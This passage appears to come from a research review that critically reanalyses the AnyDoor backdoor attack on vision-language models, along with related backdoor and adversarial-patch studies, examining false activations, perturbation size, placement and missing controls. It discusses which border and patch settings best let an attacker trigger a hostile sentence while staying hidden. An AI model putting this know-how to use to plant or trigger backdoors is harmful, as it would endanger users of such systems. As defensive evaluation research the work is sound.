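| DALL-E | Gaussian noise | 45.5 | 56.3 |

On the DALL-E images, noise cut the number of successful triggered answers from 191 to 91 of 200 and raised BLEU@4 by almost ten points. The noise probably destroyed part of the pattern, so the model went back to answering more or less as it did before the attack. Both changes help the user. The higher BLEU@4 also makes the attack harder to notice, but this helps the attacker little when the attack succeeds only about half as often.

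Noise did not raise BLEU@4 on the other two datasets, where the attack mostly still worked. Lu and colleagues call the loss of effectiveness on these datasets marginal, which understates it. Attack failures rose from 21 to 52 of 200 on VQAv2 and from 10 to 29 on SVIT, and by our calculation both increases are too large to plausibly be due to chance. The paper attributes the much bigger drop on DALL-E to synthetic images being more sensitive to noise. That may be right, but the experiment has only one synthetic dataset and one pattern for it, so that particular pattern could also be the cause.

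The cropping rows for VQAv2 and SVIT are identical, at 90.5 and 38.7. This could be a coincidence, but a copying error seems more likely. If so, nobody outside the project can tell which row is wrong, though the SVIT row is close to the result for noise on the same dataset (38.6), which weakly suggests that the VQAv2 row is the copy. The finding that cropping hardly affects the attack is then supported by only the DALL-E row and one of the other two. The 6.4-point drop in BLEU@4 for VQAv2 is also doubtful.

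### False activation

For a triggered attack, the most damaging error is false activation, in which the hostile sentence appears without the trigger. Lu and colleagues did not count these cases, and the preservation scores do not rule out a large number of them.

The hostile sentence shares no four-word sequence with an ordinary description of a picture, so it scores 0 on BLEU@4 without smoothing. The average of 45.1 on VQAv2 could therefore come from an attack that replaced 55% of the untriggered answers with the hostile sentence and left the rest unchanged. It could also come from an attack that lightly reworded every answer.

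ROUGE-L narrows the range. The hostile sentence is eight words long and usually shares only a small word or two with a normal answer, so it would score about 10 on ROUGE-L. The average is highest if all the other answers are unchanged and score 100, which gives an upper limit:

false activation ≤ (100 − average ROUGE-L) / (100 − 10)

These are the limits for the six-pixel border, with the trigger at the start of the question and, for comparison, at a random position (our arithmetic):

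| Dataset and trigger position | Limit from BLEU@4 | Limit from ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| VQAv2, start | 55% | 30% |
| SVIT, start | 59% | 43% |
| DALL-E, start | 53% | 27% |
| SVIT, random | 92% | 80% |
| DALL-E, random | 83% | 57% |

The true rates are probably well below these limits, because some of the loss in ROUGE-L must come from rewording. But even at the lowest limit, the hostile sentence could appear in up to 53 of 200 untriggered answers. If the sentence scored 20 on ROUGE-L instead of 10, the limits would rise by a few points.

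Older work on backdoors directly measured how often a model gives the attacker's chosen answer. In *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering*, Walmer, Sikka and colleagues (2021) planted backdoors in VQA models by altering about 1% of their training data. The models were supposed to answer "wallet" only when two triggers were present: a small patch in the centre of the picture and the word "consider" at the start of the question. Walmer and colleagues reported the success rate with both triggers, with the patch alone and with the word alone. They counted a case only if none of the ten human answers matched the attacker's answer, so that correctly identifying a real wallet would not count as a success.

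With patches of a single colour, the attack succeeded on up to 80.1% of questions when both triggers, the patch and the word, were present, and on almost 30% when only the word was. The model had largely learned to react to the word and often ignored the patch. The best patch designed for the attack raised the success rate with both triggers to 98.3% and cut the rate with the word alone to 1.1%. The patch alone set off the backdoor in fewer than 0.3% of cases for every design.

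They saw the same effect more strongly when they altered only 0.1% of the training data. With one solid patch, the attack succeeded 66.7% of the time when both triggers were present and 45.1% when only the word was, so the patch added little. Judged by the 66.7% alone, the two-trigger attack would have seemed moderately successful.

In a universal attack like AnyDoor, the pattern is on the camera all the time, and only the trigger word comes and goes. This leaves four combinations to test:

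| | Question without the trigger | Question with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | Clean answer, used as the reference | Should be an ordinary answer |
| Perturbed image | Should match the clean answer | Should be the target string |

Lu and colleagues report scores for the lower row. False activation belongs in the lower-left cell and is the Contain score for untriggered questions.

The upper-right cell is a smaller gap in the evidence. Nothing is hidden in the model, so the word alone should not produce the hostile sentence, but an odd word at the start of a question might change the ordinary answer. Testing the word alone would separate its effect from the pattern's.

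An experiment by Lu and colleagues suggests that activation is not very selective. They made the pattern for a trigger in capital letters, then tested the same word in lowercase. The hostile sentence still appeared in 59.5% of answers on VQAv2, 78.0% on DALL-E and 90.5% on SVIT. They present this as flexibility, which is fair from the attacker's side, but it also means that a question the attacker had not set as a trigger can activate the pattern, and some ordinary words might too.

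Recent studies of planted backdoors do count false activations. The benchmark *BackdoorVLM* (2025) reports attack success rates with and without the trigger. For triggers in the text, the rate was close to 100% with the trigger and close to 0% without it. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025) describes an attack that should start only when the question contradicts the picture, for example by calling a white curtain red. It also reports a "False Positive ASR", the attack success rate on questions that agree with the picture. All these attacks change the model in training, so their low false activation rates don't predict what a universal perturbation would do.

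How low the rate has to be depends on how many questions people ask. If each untriggered question has an independent chance f of producing the target string, the chance of at least one exposure in n questions is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), a study of backdoors in text-only agents, gives realistic values for f. Across 5,000 ordinary queries, one-word triggers caused false activations in 0.8% to 1.2% of cases, depending on the model, and two-word triggers did so in 0.2% to 0.3%. By our arithmetic, the chance of at least one exposure in 100 questions is 70% at a rate of 1.2% and 26% at 0.3%.

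A test of 200 questions is too small to detect rates like these. If the hostile sentence appeared in none of 200 untriggered answers, the 95% Wilson interval for the false activation rate would still extend to 1.9%. At that upper limit, the chance of exposure within 100 questions would be 85%. With 5,000 questions and no false activation, the upper limit would be below 0.1%. The extra questions need no trigger or human answers, because scoring them only requires searching the model's answers for the target string.

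## How the size of the perturbation changes the scores

A larger perturbation lets the attacker change more pixels or change them by more, but it also disturbs the picture more. In a triggered attack, it should therefore produce the target string more often and preserve ordinary answers less well. Lu and colleagues tested fifteen sizes on each of AnyDoor's three datasets, and their results fit the prediction about ordinary answers better than the one about the target string.

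### Three limits on size

For a pattern that covers the whole picture, ε is the most that any pixel value can change. At ε = 32/255, a mid-grey value of 128 can become anything from 96 to 160, and at 64/255 anything from 64 to 192. The photograph stays visible under the noise, which becomes easier to see as ε grows. The smallest ε in the AnyDoor study, 32/255, is twice the limit that Kim and colleagues and the VisInject study used.

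The other two limits are widths in pixels. The patch width p is the side of each of four square patches, one in each corner, and the border width b is the thickness of a noisy frame around the edge. The middle of the picture stays clean in both cases. Lu and colleagues state no cap on how far the pixels inside a patch or frame may change, so the width is the only limit. The share of a square picture that these patterns take up is

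corner patches: 4p² / W²

border: 4b(W − b) / W²

where W is the width of the picture. If Lu and colleagues made the patterns at LLaVA-1.5's input width of 336 pixels, their shares were (our arithmetic):

| Corner patch width | Share of the picture | Border width | Share of the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3.6% | 6 | 7.0% |
| 40 | 5.7% | 7 | 8.2% |
| 48 | 8.2% | 8 | 9.3% |
| 56 | 11.1% | 9 | 10.4% |
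| 64 | 14.5% | 10 | 11.6% |

The widest of the five patches is twice as wide as the narrowest, so it has four times the area. The widest border has only about 1.6 times the area of the narrowest, so large differences in score between the five borders would be surprising.

ε and the two widths have no common scale. A six-pixel border can change 7% of the pixels by up to 255 steps each, which averages at most 18 steps over the whole picture, while ε = 32/255 allows an average of 32 steps. The border is therefore the smaller perturbation by average change, but much the larger by the maximum change to a single pixel.

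### Fifteen sizes on VQAv2

Lu and colleagues made each of these patterns from 40 image-question pairs. Exact match is again computed on questions with the trigger, and the two overlap scores on questions without it. The Contain scores are never more than two points above exact match, so the table omits them.

| Pattern | Size | Exact match | BLEU@4 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | ε = 32/255 | 52.5 | 34.3 | 65.4 |
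| Whole image | ε = 40/255 | 61.0 | 38.1 | 67.0 |
| Whole image | ε = 48/255 | 56.5 | 30.0 | 62.3 |
| Whole image | ε = 56/255 | 75.5 | 28.4 | 58.5 |
| Whole image | ε = 64/255 | 77.0 | 34.5 | 62.8 |
| Corner patches | p = 32 | 3.0 | 60.1 | 80.2 |
| Corner patches | p = 40 | 78.5 | 44.0 | 72.3 |
| Corner patches | p = 48 | 87.5 | 44.9 | 68.8 |
| Corner patches | p = 56 | 74.0 | 36.0 | 70.2 |
| Corner patches | p = 64 | 87.5 | 39.3 | 68.0 |
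| Border | b = 6 | 89.5 | 45.1 | 73.1 |
| Border | b = 7 | 90.5 | 48.5 | 76.1 |
| Border | b = 8 | 87.0 | 33.3 | 61.4 |
| Border | b = 9 | 94.0 | 32.3 | 62.3 |
| Border | b = 10 | 89.5 | 34.4 | 61.9 |

The success rate of the corner patches jumps from 3.0 to 78.5 as their width increases from 32 to 40 pixels, then reaches 87.5, falls to 74.0 and returns to 87.5. Exact match probably exaggerates the first jump, since it counts near-copies of the hostile sentence as failures. The paper's default patch width is 32 pixels, the only width that failed, which is a little odd.

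The borders succeed between 87.0% and 94.0% of the time, with no trend across widths, as their similar areas would suggest. Preservation of the ordinary answers changes much more. BLEU@4 is 45.1 and 48.5 for the two narrowest borders, and between 32.3 and 34.4 for the other three. ROUGE-L drops at the same point, from 76.1 to 61.4. On this dataset, a wider border therefore gave the attacker little or no benefit and made the ordinary answers less like the clean ones.

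Lu and colleagues similarly write that a bigger budget does not guarantee better performance. They recommend borders of six or seven pixels, even though the nine-pixel border has the highest exact-match score.

### The same sizes on SVIT and the DALL-E images

The scores for the other two datasets run from the smallest size to the largest:

| Dataset | Pattern | Exact match with the trigger | BLEU@4 without the trigger |
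|---|---|---|---|
| SVIT | Whole image | 61.5, 74.0, 77.5, 79.5, 59.5 | 32.6, 29.9, 30.9, 29.9, 27.9 |
| SVIT | Corner patches | 65.0, 88.5, 96.0, 90.5, 93.0 | 33.7, 32.8, 28.2, 31.8, 28.8 |
| SVIT | Border | 95.0, 95.5, 95.0, 97.0, 96.0 | 41.4, 39.9, 41.4, 30.3, 33.9 |
| DALL-E | Whole image | 72.5, 78.5, 90.5, 72.0, 84.5 | 48.9, 43.9, 45.1, 39.5, 48.9 |
| DALL-E | Corner patches | 85.0, 83.5, 95.0, 85.0, 88.0 | 50.7, 45.3, 44.1, 43.3, 43.8 |
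| DALL-E | Border | 95.5, 87.0, 96.5, 87.0, 89.0 | 46.6, 51.9, 44.6, 42.6, 45.7 |

Including VQAv2, there are nine series of five perturbation sizes, and exact match does not rise steadily with size in any of them. It falls at 13 of the 36 steps from one size to the next. The largest size has the best exact-match score outright in only one series, the whole-image patterns on VQAv2.

BLEU@4 also changes unevenly from step to step, but its overall trend is clearer. In seven of the nine series, the largest perturbation preserves the answers less well than the smallest, by between 0.9 points (borders on DALL-E) and 20.8 points (corner patches on VQAv2). The 20.8 is inflated because the smallest patch in that series barely worked as an attack. In the other two series, both for whole-image patterns, the scores at the two sizes are the same or differ by 0.2 points.

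One series is weak evidence about size, as the 32-pixel patches show. They succeeded on 3.0% of the triggered questions on VQAv2, 65.0% on SVIT and 85.0% on DALL-E. A 32-pixel patch is evidently large enough to attack LLaVA-1.5, so the failure on VQAv2 comes from that particular pattern or dataset.

### Which sizes are unbeaten

Adding exact match to BLEU@4 would not give a meaningful ranking of the sizes. A comparison that avoids adding is to say that one size beats another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. The sizes that no other size beats are the only ones an attacker would have reason to choose. These are the unbeaten sizes out of fifteen on each dataset, by our count:

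| Dataset | Unbeaten size | Exact match | BLEU@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | Corner patches, p = 32 | 3.0 | 60.1 |
| VQAv2 | Border, b = 7 | 90.5 | 48.5 |
| VQAv2 | Border, b = 9 | 94.0 | 32.3 |
| SVIT | Border, b = 6 | 95.0 | 41.4 |
| SVIT | Border, b = 7 | 95.5 | 39.9 |
| SVIT | Border, b = 8 | 95.0 | 41.4 |
| SVIT | Border, b = 9 | 97.0 | 30.3 |
| SVIT | Border, b = 10 | 96.0 | 33.9 |
| DALL-E | Border, b = 6 | 95.5 | 46.6 |
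| DALL-E | Border, b = 7 | 87.0 | 51.9 |
| DALL-E | Border, b = 8 | 96.5 | 44.6 |

The seven-pixel border is the only size unbeaten on all three datasets. No whole-image pattern is unbeaten on any of them. If ROUGE-L replaces BLEU@4, the only change is that the eight-pixel border is no longer unbeaten on SVIT, because the six-pixel border beats it.

The 32-pixel patches are on the list only because an attack that almost never works leaves most answers unchanged, so an evaluator should first set a minimum success rate and drop every size below it. The method also treats any difference as real, however small. On VQAv2, the seven-pixel border beats the six-pixel one by two successes in 200 and 3.4 points of BLEU@4, which is weak evidence that the six-pixel border is worse.

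On SVIT, the five borders differ by only four successes in 200, so their ranking depends in practice on preservation. The borders of six to eight pixels score about 40 on BLEU@4, and the two wider ones score 30 to 34.

On VQAv2, widening the border from seven to nine pixels gains seven successes in 200 but lowers the preservation scores, BLEU@4 by 16.2 points and ROUGE-L by 13.8. If the two tests are treated as independent, a gap of seven successes would arise by chance about one time in five (p = 0.19), whereas the loss of preservation is probably much larger than the sampling error. The seven-pixel border therefore looks better for any attacker who wants to stay hidden.

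A paper that reports only the score at its best perturbation size will usually overstate the attack. The highest of fifteen noisy scores is probably high partly by chance, and the same pattern would probably score a little lower on new questions. Choosing the size on one set of questions and reporting the score on another avoids this.

### Why a larger ε cannot weaken the best attack

For whole-image patterns, some of the dips in exact match can't reflect the true strength of the attack. Every pattern that respects a limit of 56/255 also respects a limit of 64/255:

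if ε₁ < ε₂, then best attack within ε₁ ≤ best attack within ε₂

An attacker with the larger limit can always reuse the pattern made for the smaller one. The whole-image patterns nevertheless have one dip in exact match on each dataset:

| Dataset | Change in ε | Exact match | BLEU@4 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 40/255 to 48/255 | 61.0 → 56.5 | 38.1 → 30.0 | 67.0 → 62.3 |
| SVIT | 56/255 to 64/255 | 79.5 → 59.5 | 29.9 → 27.9 | 51.9 → 48.3 |
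| DALL-E | 48/255 to 56/255 | 90.5 → 72.0 | 45.1 → 39.5 | 73.5 → 69.3 |

All three scores fell under the larger limit in all three cases. A fall in exact match alone would not prove that anything had gone wrong, because AnyDoor's patterns serve two aims and the attacker might have traded some successes for better preservation. But the pattern made under the smaller limit was better for both aims, and it was also available under the larger one.

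The 59.5 on SVIT is therefore the score of one pattern, and it underestimates what an attacker can achieve with ε = 64/255, which must be at least about 79.5. A reader who took the column as a measure of robustness would conclude that LLaVA-1.5 resists a larger perturbation better than a smaller one, which cannot be right.

Sampling error is one of three possible causes of a dip like this. It could easily explain the dip on VQAv2, where the gap is nine answers out of 200 (p ≈ 0.36), but it cannot plausibly explain the gaps of 40 answers on SVIT and 37 on DALL-E.

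The second is an incomplete search. The best pattern within a limit is unknown, and a program that improves a pattern step by step may stop well short of it. Lu and colleagues blame a shortage of computation for their failed function-call targets, and the same shortage could affect the results at larger values of ε.

The third is overfitting. A looser limit lets a pattern fit the 40 training pairs more closely, including features that other pictures don't share, so it may work less well on new pictures.

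The scores on the 40 training pairs would help show whether the search stopped too early or overfitted, but Lu and colleagues report only the scores on the 200 new questions. If the pattern with the larger ε also did worse on the training pairs, the search stopped too early. If it did better on the training pairs but worse on the new questions, it overfitted.

An evaluator can also repair the series by keeping the best earlier pattern whenever a larger limit gives a worse one. On VQAv2, exact match for the whole-image patterns would then be 52.5, 61.0, 61.0, 75.5 and 77.0. The evaluator should again use separate questions to choose which pattern to keep.

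### Patches and borders that hide the picture

The same argument may fail for patches and borders, depending on how the attacker combines the pattern with the picture. Let m be a mask that equals 1 inside the patch or frame and 0 elsewhere, and let ⊙ mean pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The pattern v can be added to the picture x or can take its place:

added: x′ = x + m ⊙ v

replaced: x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ v

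If the pattern is added to the pixels, setting v to zero in the extra strip makes a wide border identical to a narrow one, so the best wide border is at least as good as the best narrow one, as with ε. If the pattern replaces the pixels, the extra strip hides part of the picture, and no fixed v can restore it because that part differs between pictures. The best wide border could then be worse than the best narrow one.

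The AnyDoor paper is consistent with either reading. Lu and colleagues describe placing patches in the corners and applying a frame, and their algorithm requires only that the pattern be zero outside the mask. Their released code should show which reading is correct.

Ten of the 13 falls in exact match are for patches and borders. Five of those ten have a p-value below 0.05 if the tests are treated as independent. The most consistent change is for corner patches between 48 and 56 pixels, where exact match fell on all three datasets (from 87.5 to 74.0, 96.0 to 90.5 and 95.0 to 85.0).

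Hiding part of the picture doesn't obviously explain these falls, since the target string is unrelated to what the picture shows. But it could contribute indirectly, because the search has to preserve ordinary answers as well as deliver the target. Hiding more of the picture makes those answers harder to preserve, which may make the target harder to deliver. It affects BLEU@4 more directly, because the model can't describe the parts that are hidden. However, a strip a few pixels wide at the edge of a photograph rarely contains the answer to a question, so hiding alone probably doesn't explain the 15-point fall between the seven-pixel and eight-pixel borders on VQAv2.

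The paper's main results allow a rough check of whether the effect of size repeats. Lu and colleagues made a second set of patterns at two sizes, this time from 80 training pairs. These are the exact-match scores for the smaller and the larger size:

| Pattern | Dataset | From 40 pairs | From 80 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, ε from 32/255 to 48/255 | VQAv2 | 52.5 → 56.5 | 57.5 → 84.0 |
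| | SVIT | 61.5 → 77.5 | 45.0 → 80.0 |
| | DALL-E | 72.5 → 90.5 | 86.5 → 96.0 |
| Corner patches, p from 32 to 48 | VQAv2 | 3.0 → 87.5 | 50.5 → 87.5 |
| | SVIT | 65.0 → 96.0 | 88.5 → 70.0 |
| | DALL-E | 85.0 → 95.0 | 85.0 → 79.5 |
| Border, b from 6 to 8 | VQAv2 | 89.5 → 87.0 | 88.5 → 92.0 |
| | SVIT | 95.0 → 95.0 | 90.0 → 72.5 |
| | DALL-E | 95.5 → 96.5 | 100.0 → 88.5 |

The larger size gave higher scores in all six comparisons for whole-image patterns, four of six for corner patches and two of six for borders. This agrees with the theory, which guarantees higher scores only for increases in ε, but six comparisons for each kind of pattern are too few to prove much.

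On SVIT, moving from 32-pixel to 48-pixel patches raised exact match by 31 points in one set and lowered it by 18.5 in the other. Regenerating the patterns changed the scores about as much as changing their size did. The two sets also differ in the number of training pairs, so one is not an exact repeat of the other.

A better experiment would make several patterns at each size from different training pairs and report the spread in scores. If scores at the same size had a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two averages of five patterns each would have a standard error of about 6 points, by our calculation. Even then, most of the gaps between neighbouring sizes in the AnyDoor tables would be hard to detect.

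### Steadier rises in other studies

Later studies of universal patches report smoother effects, partly because they use other scores. In 2024, Liu, Yang and colleagues, in *Pandora’s Box*, tested a single square patch that replaces part of the picture and is meant to make any VLM answer "Unknown". They measured success by the similarity in meaning between the answer and the target, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. These are their results for LLaVA-1.5 on images generated by DALL-E:

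| Patch width | Classification | Captioning | VQA | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.407 | 0.453 | 0.517 | 0.459 |
| 32 | 0.734 | 0.720 | 0.778 | 0.744 |
| 48 | 0.793 | 0.775 | 0.842 | 0.803 |
| 64 | 0.824 | 0.806 | 0.879 | 0.837 |

The similarity score rises with perturbation size on every task. An ordinary answer scores about 0.46 against "Unknown", and the 32-pixel patch adds 0.285 to that, while the 64-pixel patch, with four times the area, adds 0.378. Answers close to the target also raise the similarity score, so it rises more gradually with size than AnyDoor's exact-match score, which jumps between 32 and 40 pixels.

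Three sizes are also few for showing a trend. Three unrelated numbers come out in rising order one time in six, and the three tasks don't confirm the trend independently because they all use the same patch. If Lu and colleagues had tested only corner patches of 32, 48 and 64 pixels on VQAv2, their scores would have been 3.0, 87.5 and 87.5, and they would have missed the dip at 56 pixels.

Liu and colleagues also study ε, but they use it to limit the random pattern that the search starts from, and the finished patch may exceed that limit. Their value of 16/255 is therefore not comparable with Kim and colleagues' limit of the same size.

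The clearest evidence that larger patches do more damage comes from robot control. In *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) attacked three models that take a camera image and an instruction and output a robot's movements. They tested universal patches covering 2%, 4%, 8% and 10% of the camera's view and counted how often a simulated robot failed its task. The failure rate rose with patch size for all three models.

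This attack is untargeted, so any disruption counts as success. A larger patch gives the attacker more pixels to control and hides more of the scene, and both raise the model's failure rate. In a triggered attack, hiding the scene works against one of the attacker's two aims.

In the main experiments, a patch of 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of the view, already made the OpenVLA model fail every task. The 8% and 10% patches could not raise the failure rate further, so only the two smaller sizes could show an effect of size on this model.

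Xu and colleagues included a control that AnyDoor lacks, a patch of random noise with the same size as the attack patch. These are average failure rates in percent over four groups of ten tasks, at 50 by 50 pixels (the averages are our arithmetic):

| Model | No patch | Random patch | Attack patch | Share of the rise that the random patch also causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.3 | 46.7 | 100.0 | 29% |
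| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8 | 14.3 | 64.8 | 19% |
| π0 | 14.7 | 19.4 | 46.1 | 15% |

Random noise caused part of the drop in scores, but the design of the patch caused most of it. The noise does more than hide the scene, because a bright speckled square is unusual input for the model. A plain grey patch would better test the effect of only hiding the scene.

In their infrared study, Hu and colleagues varied the patch's area as a share of the person's area and reported that the attack did not strengthen steadily with size. Patches that were too small weakened the attack, while very large ones brought less stable gains and were harder to attach to clothing. They measured classification success, not VQA answers.

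In physical attacks like this one, the size in pixels changes with the camera's distance, so a limit such as p = 48 has no fixed meaning. Hu and colleagues attribute the weaker results at their longest outdoor distances partly to the patch's lower resolution in the image. Because the patch's side is a quarter of the target's height, its share of the target depends on the target's shape:

share = (h/4)² / (h × w) = h / 16w

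Here h and w are the height and width of the box around the target. By our calculation, the patch fills about 16% of the box for a person two and a half times as tall as they are wide, and about 3% for a car twice as wide as it is tall.

Hu and colleagues used the same rule to make new patches for other categories, and the attack success rate was 94.33% for people, 98.67% for dogs, 61.00% for cars and 56.00% for bicycles. They suggest that the patch covers too little of what identifies a car or a bicycle. Coverage can only be part of the reason, since the attack worked best on dogs, and a dog standing side-on is also wider than it is tall.

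## How the placement of the perturbation changes the scores

Lu and colleagues conclude that the border frame is the most effective of AnyDoor's three placements on all three datasets. Their main results table contains one exception. The highest exact-match score on SVIT, 96.0, belongs to corner patches, while the best border scores 95.0. That gap is only two answers out of 200, and the full set of fifteen sizes supports the claim better. These are averages over the five sizes of each placement, with exact match on triggered questions first and BLEU@4 on untriggered ones second (our arithmetic):

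| Placement | VQAv2 | SVIT | DALL-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 64.5 / 33.1 | 70.4 / 30.2 | 79.6 / 45.3 |
| Corner patches | 66.1 / 44.9 | 86.6 / 31.1 | 87.3 / 45.4 |
| Border | 90.1 / 38.7 | 95.7 / 37.4 | 91.0 / 46.3 |

The border has the highest exact match on every dataset, but it clearly preserves ordinary answers best only on SVIT. On VQAv2 the corner patches preserve them better, even excluding the 32-pixel patches, which almost never produced the target string.

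These averages combine the effects of placement and size. If the pictures are 336 pixels wide, the borders cover 7% to 12% of the picture and the patches cover 4% to 15%. To isolate the effect of placement, an evaluator has to compare patterns of the same area.

### What each placement touches and hides

The table shows how three patterns can affect a 336-pixel picture and the 14-pixel squares into which LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder divides it. We calculated the values ourselves, assuming that pixels inside a patch or frame can take any value. The root-mean-square change gives large changes more weight than a plain average does.

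| | Whole image, ε = 32/255 | Corner patches, p = 48 | Border, b = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pixels touched | 100% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| Largest change to one pixel value | 32 | 255 | 255 |
| Largest average change | 32 | 21 | 21 |
| Largest root-mean-square change | 32 | 73 | 73 |
| Encoder squares touched | 576 | 64 | 92 |
| Encoder squares wholly inside the pattern | 576 | 36 | 0 |

Lu and colleagues write that the border introduces minimal noise, which is right only for the average change.

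The whole-image pattern changes every square slightly but hides nothing completely. A 48-pixel patch spans 14% of the picture's width, so it can cover a small object. If the patch covers a clock in the top left corner and the question asks what time it shows, the model can only guess. A seven-pixel frame covers 2% of the width on each side. It touches more squares than the patches do, but leaves half of each edge square and a quarter of each corner square visible.

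### Borders and corner patches of equal area

The default six-pixel-wide border covers more area than the 40-pixel patches and less than the 48-pixel patches. On VQAv2, the border and the 48-pixel patches score almost the same, with 89.5 and 87.5 on exact match and 45.1 and 44.9 on BLEU@4. On SVIT, their exact match scores are also close, at 95.0 and 96.0, but BLEU@4 is 41.4 with the border and 28.2 with the patches.

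The seven-pixel border is a closer match. It covers 9,212 pixels, and the 48-pixel patches cover 9,216. A second pair, 56-pixel patches and a ten-pixel border, covers 11.1% and 11.6%. Each cell gives exact match, BLEU@4 and ROUGE-L:

| Dataset | Patches, p = 48 | Border, b = 7 | Patches, p = 56 | Border, b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 87.5 / 44.9 / 68.8 | 90.5 / 48.5 / 76.1 | 74.0 / 36.0 / 70.2 | 89.5 / 34.4 / 61.9 |
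| SVIT | 96.0 / 28.2 / 49.8 | 95.5 / 39.9 / 60.8 | 90.5 / 31.8 / 51.1 | 96.0 / 33.9 / 54.9 |
| DALL-E | 95.0 / 44.1 / 73.8 | 87.0 / 51.9 / 78.9 | 85.0 / 43.3 / 71.9 | 89.0 / 45.7 / 75.1 |

When the perturbation covers 8.2% of the picture, the border preserves ordinary answers better than the patches do on all three datasets by both overlap scores, but it does not produce the target string more often. On DALL-E, the patches produce the target string on 16 more questions than the border does, a gap that would rarely arise by chance (p ≈ 0.005).

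At about 11%, the pattern reverses, and the border produces the target more often on all three datasets, by 31, 11 and 8 answers. Its preservation scores are slightly higher on SVIT and DALL-E, but its ROUGE-L is eight points lower on VQAv2.

The border usually has the advantage, but that advantage moves from one score to the other when the area changes by three percentage points. A real effect of placement would probably be more consistent. Differences between individual patterns could explain the switch, since making a new pattern at the same size can shift exact match by 20 points or more.

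The patterns that Lu and colleagues made from 80 training pairs provide only a partial check, because they include the six-pixel border and the 48-pixel patches but not the seven-pixel border. The two sets together give six comparisons, two on each dataset. The border scores higher on BLEU@4 in all six and on exact match in five. The gap in BLEU@4 on SVIT is 13.2 points in one set and 4.6 in the other, and the average over the six comparisons is about 4 points (our arithmetic). This is fair evidence that the border preserves answers a little better, though it also covers slightly less of the picture.

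The area match assumes the picture is 336 pixels wide. LLaVA-1.5 reads pictures at that size, but Lu and colleagues do not state the size of the pictures to which they applied the pattern. If they used larger photographs and shrank them afterwards, the seven-pixel border would match wider patches, and on smaller pictures it would match narrower ones. The border's lead in preserving answers doesn't depend on picture size, because on every dataset it beats all the patches from 40 to 64 pixels on both BLEU@4 and ROUGE-L. But it also preserved answers better than the other borders on VQAv2 and DALL-E, so part of its lead may be luck with one pattern.

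No border has the area of a whole-image pattern, so that comparison needs another yardstick. The root-mean-square change is one option. A six-pixel border can reach about 68 steps, close to the 64 steps of the strongest whole-image pattern:

| Dataset | Whole image, ε = 64/255 | Border, b = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 77.0 / 34.5 / 62.8 | 89.5 / 45.1 / 73.1 |
| SVIT | 59.5 / 27.9 / 48.3 | 95.0 / 41.4 / 61.3 |
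| DALL-E | 84.5 / 48.9 / 71.6 | 95.5 / 46.6 / 76.0 |

The border does better in eight of the nine comparisons. The evidence for preferring it to the whole-image pattern is therefore much stronger than the evidence for preferring it to the corner patches. But both figures for the change are upper limits, and the finished patterns may change the image by less. The 59.5 on SVIT understates how well a whole-image pattern can do at that limit.

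### The missing control

The AnyDoor tables contain no frame or patch without an attack in it. An evaluator could add two. A blank frame, in plain grey for example, covers the same pixels and carries no pattern, and a random frame fills the same area with random pixels. With both, the evaluator could split the loss in preservation into three parts:

loss from hiding the edge = 100 − score with the blank frame

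loss from unusual pixels = score with the blank frame − score with the random frame

loss from the attack pattern = score with the random frame − score with the attack frame

For the seven-pixel border on VQAv2, the drops due to the blank frame, the random pattern and the attack pattern must add up to 51.5 points of BLEU@4. If a blank frame scored 90 and a random one 80, the attack pattern would account for 31.5 points. If a blank frame scored only 55, the model would be changing its wording in response to almost any frame, and the attack pattern would account for at most 6.5 points, unless the random frame scored above the blank one.

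Running the same test with blank corner patches would show whether the border's lead in preservation has anything to do with the attack. A thin frame may hide less important content than four squares of the same total area. In Xu and colleagues' robot study, patches of random noise caused between 15% and 29% of the rise in failures, so covering part of the image probably has some effect here too.

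These controls are for the untriggered questions. On triggered questions, neither a blank nor a random frame should make the model produce the hostile sentence, so the exact-match scores don't need these controls.

### How other attacks choose a position

*Sample-agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) attacks models that match pictures with captions. It gives the exact position and area of its universal patch, which AnyDoor does not. The patch is 38 pixels wide, sits in the bottom right corner of a 224 by 224 pixel picture and covers 3% of it.

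The metric is recall, the share of searches that return a correct match among the top results. For one version of CLIP, the right caption was among the ten best matches for 98.3% of clean pictures but only 2.5% of patched ones, so a small patch in one corner was enough for an untargeted attack on that model. The experiments use the same position throughout, so they can't show whether another corner would work as well.

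Liu and colleagues designed their *Pandora's Box* patch to make the model answer "Unknown". To place it, they tried random positions together with random starting patterns, kept the combination whose answers were closest in meaning to the target, and fixed the patch at that position. They argue that the location matters because it affects what the vision encoder attends to. Their main experiments compare three patch sizes but no locations, so how much the location matters remains unknown. The search also can't separate the effect of the position from that of the starting pattern, because it scores the two together.

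The search also tests only a small share of the possible positions. By our calculation, a 64-by-64-pixel patch fits into a 336-by-336-pixel image in 74,529 positions. The whole attack used 70,000 queries to the model, most of them presumably to improve the pattern.

For LLaVA-1.5 on VQAv2 images, the patch raised the overall similarity to the target from 0.462 to 0.829. For another model on MS-COCO images, Liu and colleagues also report attack success rates of 0.84 for VQA and 0.51 for captioning.

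One of their tests moved the patch by randomly rotating the attacked images as a defence. Rotation tilts the patch and, unless it lies at the centre, also shifts it. On the DALL-E images the overall similarity fell from 0.837 to 0.787, while clean images scored 0.459. The patch kept about 87% of its effect (our arithmetic), so it seems to work after some displacement, but how much is unclear without the rotation angles.

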